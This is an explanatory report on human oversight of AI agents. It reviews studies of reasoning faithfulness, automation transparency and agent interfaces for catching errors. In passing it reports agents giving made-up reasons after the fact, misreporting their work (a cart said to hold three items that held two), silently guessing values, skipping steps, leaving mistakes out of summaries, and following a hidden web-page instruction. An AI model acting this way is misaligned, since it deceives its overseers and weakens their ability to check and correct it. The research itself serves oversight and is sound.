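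If an agent's reasoning mentions the things it relied on only 20% of the time, the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the agent didn't rely on something. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is an even chance that an agent relied on something it should have ignored, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. If the agent's reasoning does not mention the instruction, the probability falls only from 50% to about 44%.

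Models also invent reasons for their answers. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. In some cases, the model had made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it already had, and the text gave no sign of this. Training may encourage this because it rewards reasons that people find acceptable.

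*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent's plan for a complicated database change may therefore be fairly trustworthy, since the agent could hardly work it out without writing it down. The reason it gives for opening one more folder is more doubtful, because that decision takes almost no thought.

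*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though it covered only three of them and one type of hint. The paper also points out that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor. Much of the evidence comes from single questions put to models from 2025 or earlier, so it may not hold for newer agents that work for hours. Their reasoning could be more or less faithful, and easier or harder to monitor, than the evidence suggests.

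A truthful answer can also be too vague to help. If the supervisor asks what the agent is doing in the backups folder, "removing old files" would be true under either goal. The formula treats a reply as another action, so it counts as evidence only if the agent is more likely to give it under one goal than the other. If the reply is equally likely under both, the supervisor's belief that the agent is tidying stays at 0.31.

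A better question is one the agent would answer differently under each goal, such as whether it will delete anything outside the test folder. If it would answer "no" with probability 0.95 when tidying and 0.2 when freeing space, a "no" raises the supervisor's belief that it is tidying from 0.31 to 0.68. That isn't enough to leave the agent alone with the only backup, but the supervisor can enforce the answer by blocking deletions outside the test folder.

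Supervisors can test an agent's stated reasons as well as its promises. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a method for doing this: change the factor that the model cited as decisive in its reasoning, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The scientist could try this on a copy of the project folder. If the agent says it deletes files because their contents are identical, the scientist can give it two files with the same name but clearly different contents. If it still deletes one, identical contents were not its reason.

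## Which facts about an agent's goals and reasons help a supervisor

Supervisors often infer an agent's goal too late, and when they ask about it, the answer may be vague or wrong. An interface could instead show the agent's goal, reasons and expectations from the start. Human-factors researchers have tested such displays for more than a decade, mostly with simulated military vehicles. They typically give participants automated advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often participants follow it.

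### The three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what an interface can show about an agent into three levels. The model, from the US Army Research Laboratory, builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, whose three levels are perception, understanding and projection. This table uses invented details to apply the model's levels to the agent in the project folder just before it deletes the file with the colleague's corrections.

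| Level | What the interface shows | In the project folder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal, current state and proposed action | Keep one copy of each file; next, delete the spreadsheet in the drafts folder |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Another spreadsheet has the same name and all but 12 of the same values, and the scripts use that one; raw measurements are off limits |
| 3 | Expected results and uncertainty | The scripts will still run; the deleted file can be restored for 30 days; the cause of the 12 differences is unknown |

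A scientist who saw only level 1 would probably allow the deletion, since they asked for extra copies to be removed. The level 3 prediction that the scripts will still run is true but irrelevant to the corrections. The most useful fact is that 12 values differ, because true duplicates would be identical. An agent that had compared only the file names couldn't report this, but it would give "same name" as its reason, and the scientist might realise that this isn't enough.

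In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness depends on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not require this of their own levels. A supervisor with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning in between. So the levels work better as a checklist of what a display could include than as a scale for rating the display.

Chen and colleagues also stress that transparency should not always increase trust. If an agent is unreliable, a good display should make this clear, and people should trust the agent less. The test is whether people follow the agent's advice when it is right (a correct acceptance) and overrule it when it is wrong (a correct rejection). A correct rejection can still lead to a bad result, because the person may replace the wrong advice with another mistake.

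The correct rejection rate is the closest equivalent in this research to a catch rate. Studies need to report it separately from the correct acceptance rate, because a person who accepts everything scores perfectly on correct acceptances without catching any errors.

### More correct acceptances, but no more correct rejections

Much of the recent evidence comes from a task developed at the University of Western Australia. A participant chooses between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle. The weights of these factors vary by mission, such as 45%, 45% and 10%, and conditions on the map, such as rain, can change a vehicle's scores. An automated aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other.

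*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested 131 students on 200 of these missions each, half with a less transparent display and half with a more transparent one. The Recommender was wrong in a quarter of the missions. The less transparent display showed only how the Recommender weighted the three qualities. The more transparent display also showed each vehicle's calculated scores as bars, with a symbol for every condition the Recommender had factored in. If it had left out the rain, the bar had no rain symbol, so students could find the error by comparing the bars with the map.

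Among students who saw no other information about the Recommender's reliability, the more transparent display raised correct acceptances from 85% to 91%. Correct rejections hardly changed (72% and 73%). In 100 missions, students would accept four or five more of the 75 correct recommendations but still accept about 7 of the 25 wrong ones. With the more transparent display, students also decided about a second faster and rated the work as slightly easier, although it gave them more to look at.

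The "accuracy" in the study's title refers to a measure called d′, which combines both rates to estimate how well people distinguish right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the average rates above, d′ rises from about 1.6 to 2.0. (Tatasciore and colleagues calculated it for each person before averaging and got 1.79 and 2.18.)

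Students got better at distinguishing right advice from wrong, but they also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender. Both changes made them accept more of the right advice, while their effects on accepting wrong advice roughly cancelled out. The standard model behind d′ implies that students would have rejected about 77% of the wrong advice if they had improved without becoming more inclined to agree.

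In the practice missions, this group of students worked without the Recommender. They chose the right vehicle 84% of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the Recommender and the less transparent display, they were right about 82% of the time and took about 12 seconds. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first and there were only 20 of them, but the Recommender may have done little more than save time until students could see its calculations.

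Transparency may be most useful when an aid is known to be unreliable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 people with a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Both displays showed the calculated scores, but only the more transparent one showed how the Recommender had arrived at them. Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and the researchers counted accepting a recommendation as correct only if this judgement was right too.

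The more transparent display raised correct acceptances from 88% to 94% overall. People scored lower with an unreliable Recommender when they used the less transparent display, but its reliability made no significant difference when they used the more transparent one. Seeing the calculations apparently helped people recognise good advice from an unreliable Recommender.

The more transparent display did not help people catch the highly reliable Recommender's mistakes. People rejected 65% of its wrong advice with that display and 67% with the less transparent one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the calculations when the Recommender was usually right, but the study did not track where people looked. The highly reliable Recommender gave each person wrong advice at most 12 times, so these rates are less certain than the rates at which people accepted correct advice.

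*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used this task, including two new ones. On average, people with the more transparent display accepted more right advice, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the Recommender more. They did not reject more wrong advice. In a separate experiment that the 2024 study cites, greater transparency led people to reject less wrong advice.

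### A reason that people could check

An experiment with a simulated convoy found almost the opposite pattern. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 people supervise three vehicles with the help of a software agent called RoboLeader. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from command. Over three half-hour missions, RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes to avoid hazards, and 6 of the proposals were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong proposals from command's messages, which reported, for example, that a hazard had cleared.

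One group of 20 saw only RoboLeader's recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one or four hours. On average, participants in the three groups accepted 3.25, 1.14 and 2.65 of the six wrong proposals, respectively. The table shows these figures and those for the 12 correct proposals as percentages, alongside results from the 2024 vehicle experiment.

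| Experiment | Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Weights only | 85% | 72% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Weights and calculations | 91% | 73% |
| Wright and colleagues | Recommendation only | 93% | 46% |
| Wright and colleagues | Recommendation and reason | 91% | 81% |
| Wright and colleagues | Recommendation, reason and age of report | 94% | 56% |

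A short reason raised correct rejections from 46% to 81% and made little difference to correct acceptances. It may have helped because people could see exactly what to check. Someone who read "possible roadside bomb" could look for a message from command about that bomb. In the vehicle task, students had to compare several bars and numbers with a map to find out which, if any, was wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and people in the vehicle task also started from a higher rate, already rejecting 72% of wrong advice.

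Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. An old report ought to make people more cautious, but participants had no rule for how old was too old. Wright and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity encouraged participants to defer to RoboLeader, and they count the additional wrong acceptances as complacency. The finding needs to be replicated, because each group had only 20 people, responses varied widely within groups, and eight of the 60 participants accepted all six wrong proposals.

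Wright and colleagues' second experiment suggests that the benefit of giving a reason is easily lost. Participants could now see hazards on the alternative route as well, and RoboLeader gave longer explanations that weighed all the hazards. Access to this reasoning had little effect on complacency. The cause is unclear because both the participants' information and the explanations had changed.

In the first experiment, the group that caught the most errors also gave RoboLeader the lowest average ratings for trust and usability. Its trust rating was only slightly lower than that of the group given no reasons, which could be due to chance, but the difference in usability was clearer. A company that chose between these three displays by asking users which they liked would probably have picked one of the two with which users caught fewer errors.

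### Confidence, choice and attention

If people don't check advice closely enough, an aid could show them when checking is most worthwhile. About half the students in the 2024 vehicle experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate, since 5 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 20 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were wrong.

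Tatasciore and colleagues found that the confidence labels did not improve accuracy overall. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students took almost two seconds longer and rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more of its right advice. At these rates, if 20 of 25 wrong recommendations had the lower label and 5 had the higher one, students would accept about 5 of the 20 and 2 of the 5. Students who saw no labels would also accept 7 of the 25, because the labels made students more cautious about the lower-confidence advice but less cautious about the rest.

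Confidence figures can also be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that an increase from 95% to 99% looks small, although the odds improve from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest using ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities. The Recommender's verbal labels avoided this problem but still had no overall benefit.

People might read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 people, by letting participants choose the less or more transparent display for each mission. They chose the more transparent one in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

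People were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they had the choice than when they used either fixed display. In the first experiment, they also rated the work as harder when they had to choose. The fixed displays didn't differ clearly from each other in these two experiments either, so there may have been little to gain from choosing between them. In the second experiment, the more transparent display improved people's judgement only in the last of the three blocks, which suggests that people need practice before they can use the extra information.

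A supervisor also needs time to compare an agent's explanation with other information. Tatasciore and colleagues report from earlier work that people used automation less accurately under high time pressure or with another task to do, and that transparency did not offset the loss. This is a serious limitation for a supervisor who works on something else while an agent runs.

Some people do not benefit from transparency even when they have enough time. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared no, medium and high transparency in the vehicle task. Transparency improved accuracy only for people with higher attention control, which is the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. A display can therefore improve average accuracy without helping everyone who uses it.

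### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of this research reach different conclusions, partly because they address different questions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers and found 17 suitable experiments, just over half of them military. The overall trend favoured transparency. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload. But the results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the new information fitted into the main display.

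The review recorded whether each outcome rose, fell or stayed the same, but not by how much. A small improvement in accepting good advice therefore looks the same as a large improvement in rejecting bad advice.

The model's developers were more positive. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) reported in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that, in two of their projects, performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. Three of those researchers also worked on the convoy experiment, published the same year, in which the most transparent display was not the best. A review by Bhaskara for the Australian defence department's research agency also found that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

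*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) describes a statistical analysis for which 46 randomised experiments were eligible. Thirty measured task performance, but many compared displays and tasks too different for combining them all to make sense. The ten comparable experiments analysed in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. The method assumes that the true effect differs between experiments, so it estimates both the average effect and how much results might vary in a new system.

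This result doesn't rule out an effect of transparency. Ten experiments with different tasks can easily leave the average uncertain even if some displays work well. An overall performance score can also hide a change, because it depends on how often the automation is wrong. If a display only helps people reject the automation's errors, the score will barely improve in an experiment with few errors.

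A larger meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), covered 81 studies by Rajabiyazdi's count. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it among the reviews that link transparency with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a greater workload. Rajabiyazdi considers its statistical claims only partial. Rajabiyazdi's own analysis had not yet assessed the quality of the experiments or the risk of publication bias. If researchers publish successes more readily than failures, even an uncertain average may be too favourable.

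Results from industrial settings are mixed as well. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested transparency in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary, disclosing more about increasingly capable automation brought people's trust closer to what the automation deserved, but they performed worst. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with advice from a machine-learning system. The system explained its advice with a graph of the most important measurements, a set of decision rules, or both. There was no evidence that these explanations improved the students' decisions, trust or workload.

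The disagreement is smaller if we separate accepting good advice from catching errors. The evidence that transparency helps people accept good advice is fairly strong, at least in the vehicle task, but the evidence that it helps them catch errors comes mainly from one group of 20 people in the convoy experiment.

### What carries over to AI agents

The automation in these experiments had a fixed goal. The Recommender always tried to choose the best vehicle according to the weights on the screen, and RoboLeader always tried to avoid hazards, so participants never had to detect that either had misunderstood the assignment. The vehicle experiments also compared displays that differed mostly in the reasons and expected results they showed. Participants knew the goal throughout, so these experiments provide almost no evidence on whether showing the goal helps.

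For AI agents, the goal may be the most important information to show a supervisor. Developers often complain that coding agents misread their requests. Displaying the agent's goal could reveal some of these misunderstandings before the agent acts, especially if the display put the agent's interpretation beside the user's original words. This is a reasonable guess, but experiments in which the goal was never wrong can't establish how well it would work.

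The displays also accurately showed what the automation had done. The Recommender could be wrong about the effect of the rain, but its bars showed its actual calculation, so a missing rain symbol meant it had left the rain out. A language model's explanation of its own behavior may not match what it did, so a factor missing from that explanation is much weaker evidence of an error.

Designers can get closer to the experimental conditions by taking facts from sources other than the agent's account. A file-comparison program can count the 12 differing values in the project folder, the storage system can show how long a deleted file will remain recoverable, and ordinary software can record which command the agent is about to run. The agent's stated goal and reason are still worth showing, but the scientist should be able to tell that these are the agent's own words. Expected results are predictions,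 and the scientist can trust them more if someone has tried the action on a copy first.

The form of the display may also matter. Gegoff and colleagues think their participants decided faster because the display used icons and bars, whereas added text had sometimes slowed people down in earlier studies. AI agents mostly explain themselves in text, and a long session can produce a lot of it. Supervisors who have to read a page of written reasoning may not see the faster decisions and lighter workload found in the vehicle experiments.

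Checking was also unusually easy in the experiments. The participants chose between two options, saw everything they needed on one screen, and in the vehicle task learned after every mission whether they had been right. The aid was wrong often enough to keep them alert. An agent's supervisor may have to open several files to check one statement, and nobody tells them when they miss a silent error. So the correct rejection rates of around 70% are probably higher than most supervisors would achieve with the same amount of explanation.

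The main benefit these experiments found, more correct acceptances, would also be less valuable for many agents, because people refuse agents' actions much less often than they refused the Recommender's advice. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong. At the rates in the 2024 experiment, the more transparent display would prevent about 59 needless refusals, while about three wrong actions would get through with either display. But Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so they refuse only about 30 in 1,000, and some of those refusals are presumably justified.

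For such users, a better display has to increase correct rejections. The convoy experiment suggests giving one specific reason that the supervisor can check, and leaving out details whose meaning is unclear. In the project folder, this could be a note that 12 values differ, with a link that opens both files at those values. A developer would have to test whether this works by planting errors. Faster decisions and higher trust ratings would not be enough to show that it does, since both occurred in the vehicle experiments without any increase in the number of errors caught.

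## Plans, activity records and dashboards for supervising AI agents

In the vehicle and convoy experiments, people judged one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent's supervisor may have to follow a hundred steps or reconstruct them afterwards. Most agent interfaces therefore show a plan and a record of steps as well as the result. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and found six recurring design patterns, including a visible sequence of thoughts, plans and actions. They expected this pattern to help users identify unsafe behaviour, but only if the displayed reasoning is faithful and gives enough detail for oversight without overwhelming the user.

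### The parts of an agent interface

Magentic-UI is an open-source research system from Microsoft whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how an employee might use the system to book a shuttle to work. The system asks a question if the employee's request seems unclear, then drafts a plan in ordinary language. The employee can edit the plan directly or by message, for example to correct the booking link. The agent starts only when the employee accepts the plan. During the run, the employee can take over the agent's browser, choose a different seat and hand control back.

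Each part of the interface answers a different question for the supervisor.

| Part | What it shows | The supervisor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Has it understood what I want? |
| Step list | The agent's actions and reasons under each step | What has it done, and why? |
| Summaries | A short account of each group of actions | What happened while I was away? |
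| Screenshots | The browser at regular intervals | What was on the page? |
| Live view | The browser as the agent uses it | What is it doing now? |
| Final answer | A written result and any files | What did it find or produce? |

Users can most easily correct a misunderstanding when they review the plan, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon when the user knows that only the manufacturer sells it. But a plan can't show problems that arise later, such as the agent failing to find a price.

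The step list, summaries and final answer are mostly the agent's own account of its work. The screenshots and live view show the page itself, so a supervisor can check that account against them. The interface covers the first two levels of transparency, actions and reasons, much better than the third, expected results and uncertainty. The assumptions an agent makes along the way also turned out to matter, but the interface has no separate place for them.

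### What people missed in the standard trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, reports three studies of how well people find errors in Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The researchers had designed these tasks so that the agent would sometimes make errors.

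Participants working with the agent failed in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. These rates don't show how often participants caught the agent's errors, since they could change the plan or try again.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

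In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. This approach misses silent errors, such as an estimated price that looks like any other price. Some participants had doubts but still didn't check. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

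### Flowchart, citation or specification

The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation design was a written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the assumptions that affected the answer and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The full trace was always available.

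Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the opening study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

This comparison is only suggestive, because each design had its own three tasks and the specification's may have been easier. The figures for wrong answers also come from about two dozen judgements per design. People spent the most time with the specification and consulted the full trace most often when using it, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. Some complained that the specification was hard to connect with what the agent had done, but this difficulty may have helped by prompting them to recheck the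 evidence.

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Below the agent's answer, the new interface marked each requirement as met (green tick), unknown (yellow question mark) or contradicted (red cross). It then listed the assumptions, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

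Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard trace and 77% with the new interface. The counts in this table follow from the published averages.

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
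| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface saved people about 40 seconds when they caught an error, but it didn't help them catch more errors. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected fewer correct answers, much as in the vehicle experiments.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were clearly less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a supervisor who felt unsure had good reason to look again. With the new interface, confidence was about the same in both cases. The comparison rests on only 11 missed errors with each interface, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

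The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and deliberately based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A checklist based on independent verification might do better. The study may also have understated the difference between the interfaces, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves.

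### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants in the study of the three designs who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The developers who took a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it reasoned similarly.

A sensible process rules out some errors, such as using the wrong method. The right method here is to find the aquarium's prices, multiply them by the number of visits and compare the totals, but an agent using it could still make up one of the prices. A high-level account of the run would look the same whether or not it did.

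In a made-up example, an agent's answers are right 70% of the time, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should raise a supervisor's confidence in the answer only from 70% to about 72%. People probably give it more weight than that because they compare the process with what they would have done themselves. One participant in the study said they looked more closely when the agent took a different path. This comparison is good for catching odd methods, but it won't catch an agent that takes the expected path and misreads a number.

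Partial checks can also reassure people too much. In the final study, participants often checked the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text, found no problem and missed an error elsewhere. In the aquarium task, for example, the answer could be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct.

People also used the agent's process to find errors, so hiding it would not solve the problem. One task required the agent to check whether the author of a review had a child, and a participant noticed that it had never done so. This worked because the participant compared the process with the request instead of asking whether the process sounded sensible.

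### Displays that show how the steps fit together

Microsoft's flowchart had the lowest catch rate of the three designs, but a different kind of flowchart helped people considerably. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a finished run into a flowchart. Each box is an operation, and the lines show where its output went. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or rerun the operation.

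Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks, such as screening job applications, using a chat interface either alone or with the graph. They noticed that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

The graph seems to have helped more with some errors than with others. A graph can show that data went to the wrong place, but not that the agent misread a line of text. In one task, the request mixed up two groups of news articles, so the agent posted the irrelevant ones to a chat channel and filed the relevant ones in a spreadsheet. Five of six people caught this with the graph, and one of six without it. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe. Three of six people caught this with the graph, and two of six without it.

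It can also reveal that something is missing. One participant saw branches for two spreadsheets where the task required three, and concluded, "There should be a third branch." Such an omission is hard to notice in a long list of the agent's actions.

People caught the error most often when they compared different sources, such as the request and the output. They caught it in 17 of 23 sessions (74%) when they did this, but in only 1 of 10 when they looked at the output alone. The two who looked only at the graph both missed it. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so these results don't prove that comparing sources helped. However, even without the graph, people who compared sources caught the error in 6 of 10 sessions.

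Every run in Wu and colleagues' study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether the graph would also lead people to reject runs without errors.

*DiLLS* (2026) presents a tool that organises a run into three layers: the plans and their revisions, the actions within each plan, and the detailed log of each operation. Twelve developers had 20 minutes to diagnose each of two failed runs, one with the layers and one with a chronological log. They identified an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 with the log. The layers were especially useful for finding bad plans and skipped actions. Some developers had not realised that agents skip actions.

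The developers knew that the final answers were wrong, so the experiment tested how well they could explain a failure, which is easier than noticing one. There was also no agreed list of the failures in each run, and the developers may have been mistaken about some of those they reported. Their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 on a five-point scale, but without such a list it is unclear whether the increase was justified.

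### Taking part, checking criteria and tracking goals

Some designers want the supervisor to take part in the run instead of reviewing it afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an agent for Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains each step and shows the formula and the cells involved. The user can correct that step alone. If later steps depend on it, Pista creates a new version of them and keeps the old one for comparison.

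Sixteen people used Pista for one financial task and a version without these features for another. With Pista, they felt more in control and explained more fully what the agent had done, but they completed about the same share of the task requirements (53% with Pista and 50% without). Slightly more issues were detected per session with Pista (2.12, compared with 1.75 without), but the difference includes issues the tool itself detected. The researchers did not count the issues that everyone missed, so the share of issues caught is unknown.

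Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires participation rather than better review. Their interviews offer some support for this, since several people described problems they would otherwise have overlooked, but the performance figures offer little. One participant trusted Pista enough to feel less need to check thoroughly, which could be dangerous in longer tasks.

Pista's way of showing changes may be more widely useful than its pauses. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula and its explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells. This makes the change practical to check, but it could hide an exception in one of the cells.

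VibeTrace, the tool in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), also lets users branch off from an earlier point in a run. In one case, a user saw from the trace that an agent had finished its research but had not produced the web page he wanted, and that it needed permission to write files. Such cases don't show how often a tool helps.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model does part of the checking. This model breaks a task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and the agent's files, and judges each criterion. If the work is incomplete, the model returns it to the agent with comments.

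In a test that required agents to produce 15 files, one such audit raised completion from 44% to 78% for one small model and from 92% to 98% for the largest model tested. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. The audit also ran only when the work was known to be incomplete, so the test doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag good work.

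In a separate study, eight people looked up facts about finished runs, such as how an agent had spent its time. They averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. Oversight requires being able to find information, but these people were given specific questions to answer, whereas a supervisor facing a silent error has no question to guide the search.

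A supervisor's goals can also change or get lost during a long conversation. OnGoal (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a chat interface that extracts the user's goals and has a language model judge whether each reply confirms, contradicts or ignores them. In a test, twenty people used either OnGoal or an ordinary chat interface to write an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as formal and informal language. Those who used OnGoal found that reviewing took less effort, and some liked the red marks that warned them when a reply contradicted a goal.

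They also felt that the replies met their goals more often, rating this 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 in the other group. Yet by the system's count, the replies confirmed about the same number of goals in both groups (3.7 and 3.8). OnGoal's users tended to agree with its verdicts and were more confident when they did, although they rated the accuracy of those verdicts at only 2.9 out of 5. Some changed their minds after seeing evidence they had missed, which may have been an improvement. But the study included no known errors, so it can't show whether users were judging better or deferring to OnGoal.

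The designs have had very different tests.

| Design | People | What the test can show about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's final interface | 12 | No change in wrong answers caught, with right and wrong answers mixed |
| Trace2Flow | 20 | More errors recognised, but every run had one |
| *DiLLS* | 12 | More failures identified in runs known to have failed |
| Pista | 16 | Slightly more issues detected, out of an unknown total |
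| AgentGUI | 8 | Faster look-up of facts, with no test of whether people catch errors |
| OnGoal | 20 | Less effort and more confidence, with no known errors to catch |

Only Microsoft's study measured both how many errors people caught and how much good work they rejected. Its results on error detection are also the least encouraging, perhaps because a mixture of right and wrong answers is harder to judge than a run known to have failed.

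*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) raises a more basic concern about what the agent puts in its summary. If the agent leaves out a mistake, a better layout won't reveal it.

### A goal display for the project folder

The following goal display is a proposal based on these findings. It still needs testing, and its details are invented. It shows what the scientist would see just before the agent deletes the file with the colleague's corrections.

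| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | "Clean up the project files"; the agent's reading is to keep one copy of each file and archive older material | The scientist's request and the agent |
| Current subgoal | Remove duplicates | The agent |
| Assumptions made | Spreadsheets with the same name have the same contents | The agent |
| Limits in force | The agent cannot change raw measurements; it can delete anything else in the folder | The access settings |
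| Departures from the plan | The plan was to compare contents; the agent compared only names | The accepted plan and the command record |
| Next irreversible step | Delete 14 files, with recovery possible for 30 days | The pending command and the storage system |
| Outside evidence | 13 files match the copies that will remain; one differs in 12 values, and a colleague edited it last | A file-comparison program and the storage system |

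The assigned goal appears in the scientist's own words beside the agent's interpretation because many misunderstandings of coding requests came from gaps in the request. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests that interfaces should help users examine how an agent interprets a task. In this case, comparing the two wordings probably wouldn't reveal the problem, since removing duplicates fits both.

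*Babysitting AI Agents* also recommends organising a trace by goals and subgoals instead of by time, and the results with layered views offer some support for this. Showing the current subgoal lets the scientist see what a particular deletion is for. The subgoal should be brief and clearly marked as the agent's claim, because "remove duplicates" is the kind of reasonable-sounding process that persuades people.

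The display has a field for assumptions because few people in the aquarium task noticed that the agent had guessed a price or where the family lived. People praised the lists of assumptions in Microsoft's later designs, and two people used them to find errors. But the final interface also had such a list, and people did not catch errors at a higher rate with it. The display should therefore show the assumption that could do the most damage first and let the scientist reject it.

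This field shows the limits in force because of what happened to Summer Yue's emails. It lists only limits that the software enforces, since repeating her instruction to wait would have been falsely reassuring. Feng and colleagues found that few agent systems show whether their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain an agent's actions, is still working. That information would also belong in this field.

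Developers using the layered views were better at finding skipped actions, which supports including a field for departures from the plan. Participants in Microsoft's opening study also wanted to see more clearly what had changed when the agent revised its plan. Ordinary software can detect some departures, such as a planned comparison for which the agent ran no command. Detecting others requires judgement, and a model used for this will make mistakes.

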